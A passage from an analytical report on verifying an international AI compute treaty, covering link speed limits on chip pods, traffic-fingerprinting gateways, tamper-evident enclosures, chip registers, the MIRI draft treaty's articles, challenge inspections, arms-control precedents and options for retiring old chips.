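The speed limit is hard to set because a busy commercial service can send far more data than the 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart estimate for text inference on 128 chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbot services often send each token separately, with about 200 bytes of packaging. At the paper's assumed 2,000 tokens per second per chip, 128 chips would send about 51 MB/s. That is four times the traffic of low-communication training, so a simple speed limit couldn't allow this kind of inference and still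 block the training. Operators could avoid the problem by sending bare text across the boundary and adding the packaging outside, which would reduce the traffic to 1 MB/s at about four bytes per token.

Loading a model is easier to arrange. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests delivering licences to isolated chips through data diodes, which pass data in one direction only. A diode could also let a model into a pod at high speed while the outgoing connection stays slow. The treaty would still have to limit how often operators load models. Otherwise they could use the pods for reinforcement learning, loading each new version of a model and sending out only the text of its attempts.

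### Recording what crosses the boundary

To see what the traffic allowed under a speed limit contains, an inspector also needs a network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds taps between servers much more practical than taps between chips. Tapping the links inside a server would mean modifying Nvidia's proprietary NVLink hardware, which carries data at rates approaching a terabyte per second. Links between servers carry about 100 GB/s through more open and replaceable equipment.

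Even at 100 GB/s, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. The samples are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the owner shares the keys, and researchers don't yet know how to work out from them exactly what a cluster computed. A link limit makes recording much easier. At 1 MB/s, the same drive would hold everything a pod sent in eleven and a half days.

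Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that checks traffic without giving the inspector the operator's data. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator routes all outside traffic through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's address label that could hide a message. It uses random numbers that the operator and the inspector generate jointly.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
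4. It computes a fingerprint of the contents and sends only the fingerprint to the inspector. The operator can check this, because an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives.
5. Later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work.

If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 random records would expose it with 96% probability.

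The team has not built the gateway yet. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, but other researchers have run similar packet-cleaning equipment at 100 gigabits per second. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

The design places the gateway between a data centre and the outside world, so it would not stop 10,000 chips inside from training together. For an interconnect cap, each pod would need its own gateway, which would also have to enforce the speed limit.

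An operator could still hide data in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a serious problem for keeping a model inside a facility, but it matters little for a link cap, because a 128-chip pod leaking at the same rate per chip would send only about 3 KB/s, roughly 1/4,000 of what low-communication training needs.

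Power meters could provide a separate check. If a cluster uses more electricity than its declared work should need, it may be doing undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such measurements are imprecise and that reasonably accurate accounting might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but miss more.

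Owners will worry that a rival state's monitoring devices contain spying equipment. Both sides could agree on one simple, published design, scan the devices before installing them, and take apart a random sample. They could also keep the devices off the internet.

### Sealing the servers

A technician can reconnect a cable in seconds, so the limits need physical protection. If the servers were inside an enclosure with one controlled connection through its wall, no one could add a cable or bypass the limiter without leaving traces. The enclosure could surround a single server, a rack or a group of racks.

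The FlexHEG design, which has a separate processor and a sealed enclosure, was mainly meant for modified chips, but parts of it would fit old ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes adding a tamper-evident enclosure and replacing the network adapter with one that checks and encrypts traffic. Petrie and colleagues also mention bolt-on power monitors, and controls on the network switches inside a server-sized enclosure. A new chip could contain fuses throughout its circuits that disable it if someone breaks in. These can't be added to an old chip, but capacitors outside the chip could destroy it with a voltage surge instead. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas described tests of self-destruction for AI chips using commercially available products.

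If inspectors can visit, a treaty may not need chips to self-destruct. Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler and probably need no battery, and a false alarm doesn't ruin an expensive chip. If a state left the treaty, however, the enclosures would only show that it had broken the seals.

Heat and repairs make enclosures harder to build for AI servers than for the small security processors that companies already sell in tamper-responsive cases. Eight H100s give off about 5.6 kilowatts of heat, and the air or water that removes it has to pass through the enclosure's wall. Every repair also gives the operator a reason to open the enclosure. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around the chips, but they have to be opened more often, and one successful break-in exposes more chips.

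Development is at an early stage. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported work on a FlexHEG prototype that would cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The processor can't be an H100 at that price. They didn't intend the prototype to meet all their security requirements. TamperSec, a company developing enclosures for AI hardware, was hiring engineers, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong.

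*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years of work and produce something usable in one to three years. A full programme, including automated checks of what the chips compute, would cost $10 million to $100 million. This is small compared with the price of the chips, so lack of money is unlikely to delay the work.

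### A site with 10,000 H100s

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 eight-chip servers, and each server has eight fast network ports (one per chip), two ports for storage and customer traffic, and one for administrators. Inspectors would have to know where each of the 13,750 ports leads. The amount of equipment needed depends on where they draw the boundary.

| Boundary | Enclosures | Slowed connections | Fast cables to remove | Chips that can still train together |
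|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each server | 1,250 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Each group of 16 servers | 78 | 78 | up to about 10,000 | 128 |
| The whole building | 1 | 1 | None | 10,000 |

Sixteen-server pods look like the best compromise. They can hold large models that may not fit on eight chips, and they need far fewer enclosures. The 78 pods use 1,248 servers, leaving two spares. Each pod keeps the cables between its servers and its switches but loses the cables from those switches to the rest of the network. In many existing clusters, one switch connects servers that would end up in different pods, so technicians would have to rearrange the cables first.

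MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes sheet-metal enclosures with filters, sensors and jammers, meant to stop even a state from sneaking data past the monitored cables. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. For $200 million to $400 million of H100s, that is at most $2 million to $4 million, or roughly $25,000 to $50,000 per pod. The estimate leaves out labour and comes from three weeks of desk research on newer chips. But it assumes a stricter standard than a link cap needs, since the enclosures are meant to hold hidden channels to a few kilobits per second.

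On a return visit, an inspector would:

- check the seals on each enclosure, and compare camera recordings with the log of every time someone opened it
- trace every cable that leaves a pod and confirm that unused ports are still blocked
- send test data through the slowed connection to measure its real speed
- unplug the pod from the outside and ask all 128 chips for signed reports, so that a chip somewhere else can't answer in place of a missing one
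- open some servers at random to look for hidden radios, network adapters or drives.

The last check can be effective with a small sample. To link all 78 pods in secret, the operator would have to alter at least one server in each, or about 6% of all the servers. A random sample of 47 servers would have a 95% chance of including an altered one, though the inspector would still have to recognise the alteration.

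Ordinary cameras are easy to buy, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the tamper-proof models nuclear inspectors use aren't commercially available. It names one ordinary security camera that seems suitable, but says that the camera's ability to stamp footage with the time and place could not be confirmed.

Repairs would be the biggest daily burden. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which would mean nearly five a day at this site. If every failure required a repair, staff would open each pod about 22 times a year. They could instead leave broken servers in place until the next inspection, but with monthly visits, up to 145 servers, or 12% of the site, could be out of use. A large site might therefore need permanent on-site inspectors. Ansari considers on-site inspection usable today but notes that it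 takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### Racks that share one fast network

For Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the natural boundary is the rack. Splitting it into smaller pods would mean disabling NVLink connections, which are the main reason to buy such a system. Enclosing whole racks would take less equipment, since 56 racks of Blackwell chips have about the same capacity as the 1,250 servers in the example. The racks' dimensions follow an open standard, so one enclosure design could fit many of them. The racks are also easier to leave sealed than Google's TPU clusters. If one chip fails, the others can still communicate through the switches, whereas a failed TPU interrupts the grid that connects its neighbours.

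Cooling is harder, because a Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The chips alone in a rack of 72 produce about 86 kilowatts, and the rack needs liquid cooling, so pipes have to pass through the enclosure.

Encryption inside the rack also makes it harder for inspectors to check what the rack is computing. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company announced in early 2026, encrypts all NVLink traffic among its 72 chips, according to VentureBeat. Inspectors who tapped those links would record only encrypted data unless the owner shared the keys. The encryption doesn't weaken a speed limit at the edge of the rack.

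That matters because one enclosure can hold enough chips to exceed a strict training limit without any outside connection. MIRI draws its example boundary around eight racks. With 72 Blackwells in each, the racks would have the capacity of about 1,440 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about 20 days. A single rack would need a little over five months, and a pod of 128 H100s would need seven and a half. A treaty with a limit that low would need inspectors to monitor the work inside enclosures, in addition to restrictions on the links between them.

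### Whether one to two years is realistic

Scher and colleagues estimate that retrofitting chips that states already track would take one to two years. That seems reasonable for the simplest measures, because cables, seals, cameras and slow network ports already exist, but optimistic for enclosures meant to withstand attack by a state. Scher and Thiergart allow up to three years, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives an estimate of two to four years for a complete FlexHEG system, even if fitting it to current data centres is straightforward.

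Installing the equipment would take a large but feasible number of people. The 4.3 million H100s and H200s in the January 2026 estimates would fill about 34,000 pods of 128 chips. If a crew needed a week for each pod, about 670 crews could finish in a year. Older chips and Blackwells would add to the work, as would small sites, where a crew might travel far to seal a few servers.

The harder condition to meet is that states already track the chips, because a crew can only fit equipment to a chip that someone has found. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that nobody monitors about a million chips, and faster installation would not help with those. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that existing chips will be difficult to trace, though states could perhaps confirm the locations and owners of many of them afterwards.

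Scher and colleagues' draft deals with this by making states locate existing chips and giving inspectors continuing physical access to them. It also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An owner could keep two eight-chip H100 servers without monitoring, but not a single 72-chip Blackwell rack, which counts as about 180 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who found a larger unmonitored cluster wouldn't have to prove what it was computing.

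### Chips that leave the cluster

The main weakness of outside equipment is that it does not limit chips that someone removes from the cluster. If the operator of the example site took 16 servers out of a pod and connected them elsewhere, the limiters on the other 77 pods would keep working and their traffic records would be accurate. The site's power use would fall by about 1%, which a small change in workload could also cause.

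An operator could hide such a theft among repairs by labeling working chips as broken. With nearly five failures a day, broken parts could leave the building about 1,750 times a year. Inspectors would have to check each chip that leaves, or keep failed chips on site until they can.

Seals and cameras may reveal that chips have been removed, but perhaps only at the next inspection. An operator who moved all 10,000 chips to a hidden site could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. If inspections took place every three months, the run could be over before anyone noticed the empty racks. Inspectors can only tell that chips are missing if a register lists which ones should be there.

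## Declaring old chips and checking that the list is complete

An inspector can check a register's accuracy by visiting the listed sites and counting the chips. Checking that the register is complete is much harder, because the most dangerous chips are the ones nobody listed. A treaty therefore needs rules about what owners must declare and sources of information that don't depend on the owners.

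### What the register should contain

The most detailed draft, which Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025, has a single register and no separate category for legacy chips. A separate category is unnecessary there because inspectors would monitor every large cluster, whatever chips it contains. The distinction between legacy and new chips matters under an interconnect cap, because a legacy chip stays within the cap only if firmware, outside equipment or an inspector keeps it there.

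Recording each chip's status in one register would work better than keeping a separate list of legacy chips. A chip's status can change when an owner adds a retrofit or a retrofit fails, and moving entries between lists would create errors that look like missing chips. Status also shouldn't be inferred from the model name or year of manufacture, because a factory might make the same model with and without the link mechanism during a changeover, much as Nvidia sold A100 cards with and without a security chip.

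A useful entry would look something like this:

| Entry | Purpose | How an inspector can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and part number | Gives the chip's capacity and security features | Read the label, compare it with the maker's records |
| Serial number and public key | Distinguishes the chip from identical ones | Ask the chip for a signed report |
| Owner and main user | Identifies who could run a large training job | Read sales and rental contracts |
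| Site, building and pod | Tells inspectors where to look | Visit the site |
| Connections and their speeds | Shows how many chips could train together | Trace cables and send test data |
| Link-restricted, retrofitted or unrestricted | Shows what enforces the cap | Check firmware reports and seals |
| Running, stored, broken or in transit | Explains why a chip may not answer | Visit the site, check shipping records |

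Scher and colleagues ask for the location, type and quantity of chips, their connections, and serial numbers or other identifiers if they exist. Under a link cap, declarations would also include each chip's retrofit status. The list would be easy to store, since 19 million entries of a thousand characters each take up 19 GB.

Identifying chips reliably is harder, because an owner can swap labels. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using the secret keys built into some chips, but warns of serious open questions about how secure those keys are. If inspectors only need to check chips occasionally, it may be enough to stick glitter to each chip, photograph the random pattern and check on the next visit that the pattern still matches the photograph. This would also work for chips that can't produce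 signed reports.

### Mixing old and new chips

The register should also let inspectors see where owners have combined legacy and link-restricted chips. A simple rule would allow only one kind of chip in each pod. If a legacy chip can exchange data with restricted chips faster than the cap allows, the whole group should count as legacy, and the owner would have to limit it with outside equipment.

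The treaty should also forbid manufacturers to exempt a customer's old chips from the new chips' speed limit. Legacy pods and restricted pods should have the same maximum size, so that an operator can't move the heavy part of training to one huge legacy cluster.

Allowing only one kind of chip in each pod would make repairs more awkward. An owner couldn't replace a failed legacy chip with a new restricted one, because the new chip would restrict its links to the legacy chips around it. Owners would need a supply of legacy spares, and the register would have to include those spares even while they are in storage.

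### Article V of the MIRI draft

Article V covers every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must find these clusters, bring them into facilities it has declared to the treaty body, and submit the register. It must update the register at least every 90 days. A state that plans to move AI chips must give at least 14 days' notice. The move can't begin until the treaty body approves it, and inspectors may watch it.

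Private owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could normally stay where they are, if the owners can add enough security and monitoring. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. States would not be allowed to spread chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor. The draft suggests, for example, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

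Repairs could generate more transfer requests than the treaty body can review individually. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, the rate that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 20 million chips would have about 9,600 failures a day. If a tenth of these required sending a chip away, the treaty body would receive almost 1,000 requests daily. It would probably have to give standing permission for shipments to approved workshops, with a record of each chip's serial number.

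Updating every 90 days is also slow for an industry that grows this fast. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it increases by about a quarter between updates. Since every transfer needs approval, the treaty body could update the register whenever it approves one.

### Why the line is at 16

The draft treats chips as one cluster if they meet any of these tests:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
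- They are networked to work on the same jobs.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore form a cluster, even if no cable connects them. A group of 32 TPU v6e chips also counts. The draft doesn't define "the same place" precisely, so a final text would have to specify whether neighbouring buildings count.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so private owners are unlikely to exceed it by accident. But it would be a weak limit on training. It equals about 3.1 GB/s, which is three times the BIS example for a whole pod and about 240 times what Scher and Thiergart estimate for low-communication training, so two sites could stay below it and still train a model together. The test about shared jobs covers that case, but an inspector would find it much harder to learn what the operator uses a link for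 than to measure its speed.

The size limit of 16 H100-equivalents comes from the draft's limits on training. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which training needs approval. They take two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which the draft bans training. A small owner could therefore reach the approval level but would find it impractical to reach the ban level.

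The limit also exempts almost all private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It does cover some small institutions. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues say the treaty body might need to lower the limit to eight, but they expect even clusters of 16 to be challenging to find, and smaller ones would be harder.

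The two-year figure is less reassuring if groups of chips at different sites can be used together. Four sites with 16 H100s each could reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months if the slow connections between them reduced their speed only slightly. The draft forbids this, and it also restricts research into decentralised training that would let developers avoid monitored sites. But enforcing the ban would require someone to notice four ordinary rooms with two servers each. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites will become nearly as efficient as training in one place. They conclude that rules must cover small data centres as well as large ones.

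### Following new chips from the factory

A register would be out of date on its first day if nobody tracked new chips. If the stock is 40 million H100-equivalents and grows 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers would sell about 14 million more during the 120 days that Article V allows.

Article VI of the MIRI draft therefore has inspectors follow new chips from the factory to installation in a declared cluster. Monitoring covers production of the main processors and their high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The governing council, initially the United States and China, may also limit yearly production.

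Trade between members would normally receive approval, while sales to countries outside the agreement would normally not. The rules for chipmaking machines are stricter. Even a sale between members needs the council's unanimous consent, because a country could build factories and then leave the agreement.

Checking that the list is complete looks feasible because few companies can make the chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that perhaps two or three plants support the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. China's chip industry is the main exception, so the plan depends on Chinese factories admitting inspectors.

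The factory is also the best place to confirm that each new chip contains the mechanism a link cap requires. Once these checks begin, the number of undeclared legacy chips should stop growing, except through theft and secret production. Inspectors would still have to find the chips that left the factory before then.

### Comparing declarations with production records

Proving that a state has no hidden chips is harder than proving that it has the chips it declared. Harack and colleagues point out that the problem is more manageable when the total number of chips is known. If inspectors can account for most of that total, a state could be hiding no more than the remainder.

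The calculation is simple:

unexplained chips = chips made − chips declared − chips certified as destroyed − chips in clusters too small to declare

Small percentage errors still matter because the stock is so large. At the end of 2025 it was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so a 2% error would be 400,000, enough for four of the 100,000-chip clusters in the earlier example. To rule out even one such cluster, the error would have to be below 0.5%, or below 0.25% if the stock were 40 million.

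The last term in the formula is a particular problem for the MIRI draft, which exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from the register. If small owners held 2% of the stock, 400,000 H100-equivalents would be legally missing from the register, and a state could claim that its hidden chips were among them. Scher and colleagues ask states to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. They considered requiring registration of every such chip but left it out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters. A treaty could close much of the gap by asking small owners to submit their chips' serial numbers once, without moving the chips or admitting inspectors.

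Serial numbers also allow a better check than comparing totals. Nvidia knows which chips it made, so inspectors could look for each serial number in the register and ask about those that don't appear. For chips sold to a server maker, inspectors would also need the server maker's sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting the previous few years of such records from chipmakers, distributors and companies such as Dell and Supermicro. They argue that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point.

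Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips, so inspectors would learn much less about them from sales records. They would have to work from the records of the companies that manufacture those chips. Shipments of high-bandwidth memory could provide a rough cross-check, because each chip model uses a known amount of it.

Inspectors can check whether a register is complete by tracing a random sample of chips, but they need to draw the sample from the manufacturers' production records. A sample from the register itself can reveal false entries but not chips that the owner left out. Suppose a violator has hidden 0.5% of all chips. If inspectors choose 600 serial numbers at random from the production records and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden chip.

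The hidden cluster would be hard to recognise. If honest owners had lost track of another 2% of chips, the same sample would contain about 12 chips missing for innocent reasons and three from the hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to investigate all 15, and some would lead to a reseller that has closed or to a country that never recorded the import.

Smuggled chips also make it harder to check that the list is complete. The manufacturer's records point to the country of the first buyer, which may be unable to present the chips, while the country that has them may not want to admit how it got them. An amnesty for chips that owners declare in the first few months would give both countries a reason to correct the record.

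Production records also miss chips that a country makes in secret. Harack and colleagues note that the money and skilled staff a country uses in its known factories aren't available for hidden ones, which gives a rough limit on secret output. For Huawei, whose known output is uncertain, that limit would be very loose.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

The other approach is to look for the buildings that house the chips, and how well this works depends mainly on the buildings' size. Scher and colleagues propose starting with the largest clusters, and they give a schedule and a rough judgement of how hard clusters of each size would be to find.

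| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Monitoring in place by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Challenging |

Most chips are in large clusters, so this order would bring most of the capacity under monitoring quickly, even though most clusters would be added later. But the schedule doesn't match Article V, which requires every covered cluster to be in a declared facility within 120 days. If states need two years to find the smallest clusters, many would unintentionally break the treaty in its first months. A drafter should put the staged deadlines into Article V.

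Satellites are best at finding the largest sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large building, an electrical substation and equipment that gives off a lot of heat. Burying the power lines wouldn't hide it, because the digging would take a long time and satellites could see it. A state might instead put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a data centre.

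These methods become much less useful for sites just below 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of around that size, but Scher and Thiergart thought a 5,000-chip site would use too little electricity to be detected that way. A violator who knows roughly how small a site must be to escape detection can split a cluster into sites of that size.

For smaller sites, inspectors would depend more on documents and people. They could interview cooling technicians, equipment sellers and construction crews about the data centres they have worked on or supplied. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of undeclared chips. Governments could also offer to buy chips, or offer owners cheap electricity at a monitored facility.

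The draft protects whistleblowers by cancelling any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, and by requiring member states to offer them and their families asylum or similar protection. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size. Harack and colleagues are more sceptical of staff evidence when the stakes are high, because a government can choose loyal employees and keep inspectors away from anyone who saw a violation. The small clusters that satellites miss also need few staff, so there may be nobody to report them.

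Declared sites can also provide clues. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive regular usage reports, and that inspection findings should match them. If a site reports that 10,000 chips are running but uses enough electricity for only 8,000, the other 2,000 may be somewhere else.

### Challenge inspections

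When this evidence points to an undeclared site, a state can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a place that isn't on the register. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, the host country must give access within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches matter because a crew could load a few hundred chips onto a truck in a day.

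The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If intelligence services had a list of 1,000 suspicious buildings in one country, inspectors would need 50 years to visit them all, so they would have to choose carefully.

A bigger weakness is that the council must unanimously approve every challenge inspection, so the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips, could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would make the other side suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what is in the building. A rule that the inspected country has no vote would be stronger, though it might be harder to negotiate.

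The country asking for the inspection may also hesitate, because it may have to share satellite images or a spy's reports to persuade the council. Harack and colleagues warn that this can reveal how the country gathers intelligence. They therefore regard intelligence as a useful supplement to cooperative checks, but not a replacement.

### What earlier treaties show

START I, a 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared weapons under a confidential agreement, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

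A treaty would have to cover millions of chips instead of a few thousand missiles and bombers, and most of the chips belong to companies that can sell them. Satellites also can't count chips inside a building. But one missing chip matters much less than one missing missile, because a violator needs thousands of chips to train a large model. A chip register can therefore tolerate some errors that a missile register couldn't, as long as the missing chips aren't enough to build a cluster.

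The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison in one respect because it covers private industry. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. Members have declared 97 facilities that once made chemical weapons, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. MIRI's challenge inspections are modeled on the convention's. Chips are easier to track in one way, because so few factories can make advanced ones. They are harder to police in another, because the same H100 can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a banned model the next, whereas a chemical weapons plant has little legitimate use.

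Nuclear safeguards are the closest model for chip accounting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Inspectors compare an operator's records with the material they find. They have to weigh and sample much of that material, so their totals include measurement errors. Chips come in whole units with serial numbers, which should make an exact count possible.

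The IAEA's history also shows that a register can miss undeclared material. Intelligence from member states helped expose undeclared enrichment in Iran and prompted the agency to demand a special inspection over undeclared plutonium in North Korea. Since 1997 a model agreement has given inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. Inspectors under a chip treaty would need similar powers from the start, because a hidden cluster could finish a large training run within weeks.

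### Secrecy, cost and time to hide

Armed forces that rely on AI won't want a rival to know where their chips are. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, though Scher and colleagues accept that other members might find this unfair. Harack and colleagues argue that inspectors in a data centre would see little beyond what they came to check, as long as the host keeps its AI chips away from other military equipment.

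That wouldn't help if the location itself is the secret. For such cases, Harack and colleagues describe a data centre in a shipping container:

1. Experts from both sides check the chips at a shared facility and seal them inside the container.
2. The owner moves the container wherever it likes.
3. Sensors inside report that nobody has tampered with the chips, through a network that hides where the signal comes from.
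4. If contact stops for longer than an agreed time, the owner must bring the container back for inspection.

The register would then show which chips are in the container but not where it is, so the count would remain complete. Harack and colleagues call the method highly speculative. A rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and use the timing of the sensors' reaction to work out the container's position. Broken chips could not be fixed until the container returned to the shared facility. The method might suit a few military clusters, but it would be a poor way to handle millions of commercial chips.

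Collecting small clusters looks affordable. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying 400,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $12.5 billion, a little over 1% of what Epoch AI expects companies to spend on AI chips and data centres in 2026. If the United States seized the chips instead, its constitution would require it to compensate the owners. Neither buying nor seizing would recover chips from owners determined to hide them.

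Harack and colleagues consider frequent inspections of millions of chips infeasible. They would have inspectors examine each data centre thoroughly once, then return for random checks and challenge inspections, and when the hardware changes.

Owners can reasonably object that they have done nothing wrong. A university lab with 24 H100s might have to send them to another building, wait for approval before moving them again and answer inspectors' questions. Keeping ownership and remote access would reduce the burden, but less so for researchers who need to work on the hardware itself. Governments could give owners a reason to cooperate by making access to new chips depend on following the rules, as Belfield suggests for companies that train the largest models. This would work best on companies that want to keep expanding, and hardly at all on someone who already has enough chips for a secret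 project.

The schedule also helps anyone who wants to hide chips. If inspectors start with the largest data centres, owners of smaller clusters have months to move their chips, and a large owner may try to remove some before inspectors arrive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose that states track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect and send staff to the major data centres on the first day. The draft also forbids owners from splitting a cluster to get below the limit.

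An early reference date would help more. A treaty could require each state to account for every chip that production and sales records show was on its territory on a date before the negotiations began. The state would then still have to account for chips that disappeared during the talks or the first 120 days. It could claim that the owners had scrapped them, so the treaty body would need a way to tell scrapped chips from hidden ones.

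## Retiring, storing or destroying old chips

To tell scrapped chips from hidden ones, a treaty has to control how chips are removed from the register. It also has to set rules for chips that nobody will retrofit, perhaps because the maker has written no update for them or outside equipment would cost too much.

The owner of such a chip has five options. They differ most in how quickly the chip could return to a large cluster if the owner cheated or the state left the treaty.

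| Option | Cost to the owner | What an inspector must check | Time to return to a large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in small separate groups | No large training jobs | That the groups stay small and apart | Days |
| Use under inspection | Monitoring and some loss of secrecy | What the chips compute | None, because the cluster still exists |
| Sealed storage | All income, up to $24,000 a year per H100 | Seals and the number of chips | Days from a rack, about three months from a warehouse |
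| Trade-in for a link-restricted chip | New servers and lost working time | The old chip's identity and what happens to it | Never, if the old chip is destroyed |
| Destruction | The resale value, about $22,000 to $27,000 per H100 | The chip's identity, then its destruction | Never |

MIRI's draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, as long as owners don't network them or rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring. This exemption suits a university lab better than a retired data centre. Splitting one million H100s this way would create 62,500 groups, far too many to visit, and a few trucks could bring 1,000 of the chips together within days.

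Keeping old chips in use under inspection costs the owner the least because the chips keep earning money. But a state that expelled the inspectors would have a working cluster the same day.

Sealed storage is slower to reverse, but expensive because the owner gives up rental income. An index of actual rentals was at $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A chip rented out all year at that rate brings in about $24,000 before electricity and other costs, which is roughly its resale price. Storage therefore makes most sense for a short treaty or a trial period. The H100s in eight-chip servers are removable modules that need a matching board, so inspectors could slow a return to use by storing the modules and boards separately.

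### What owners do with old chips now

Most chips are still usable after ordinary disposal. Microsoft and Alphabet write off the cost of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half, according to IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026). Amazon shortened its write-off period from six years to five for some equipment in 2025.

Large operators often keep chips running after they have written them off. The cloud company CoreWeave has contracts for A100s, a 2020 design, that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *The Second Contract* that credit agreements forbid CoreWeave and two other cloud companies, IREN and Nscale, to sell their AI servers in the normal course of business. Chips that stay in place are easier for inspectors to count.

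Other owners do sell, sometimes whole clusters at once. In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions offered 300 racks with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that cluster could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in MIRI's draft in about ten days. Buyers can also go through a broker such as Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July. It has had requests for anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, SiliconANGLE reported in *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

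Nobody has published a reliable figure for the number of chips resold. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) estimates that upgrades displaced $4.2 billion of business AI chips in 2025 and 2026. At the $2,800 to $4,500 that the company quotes for a used A100, $4.2 billion would buy 930,000 to 1.5 million A100s, but Epoch AI counts only 0.9 million sold since 2022. Either the estimate includes many more expensive chips or it is too high.

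There is more evidence on prices, though most of it is asking prices and dealers' estimates. IntuitionLabs reports Compute Exchange's price ranges for the third quarter of 2026 as $22,000 to $27,000 for the H100 used in eight-chip servers and $7,000 to $9,500 for an 80 GB A100. Stoa, another trading venue, shows prices of $25,860 and $9,490 for the same chips on its home page, *The market behind AI hardware*. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* gives a lower range of $15,000 to $20,000 for retired H100-class chips.

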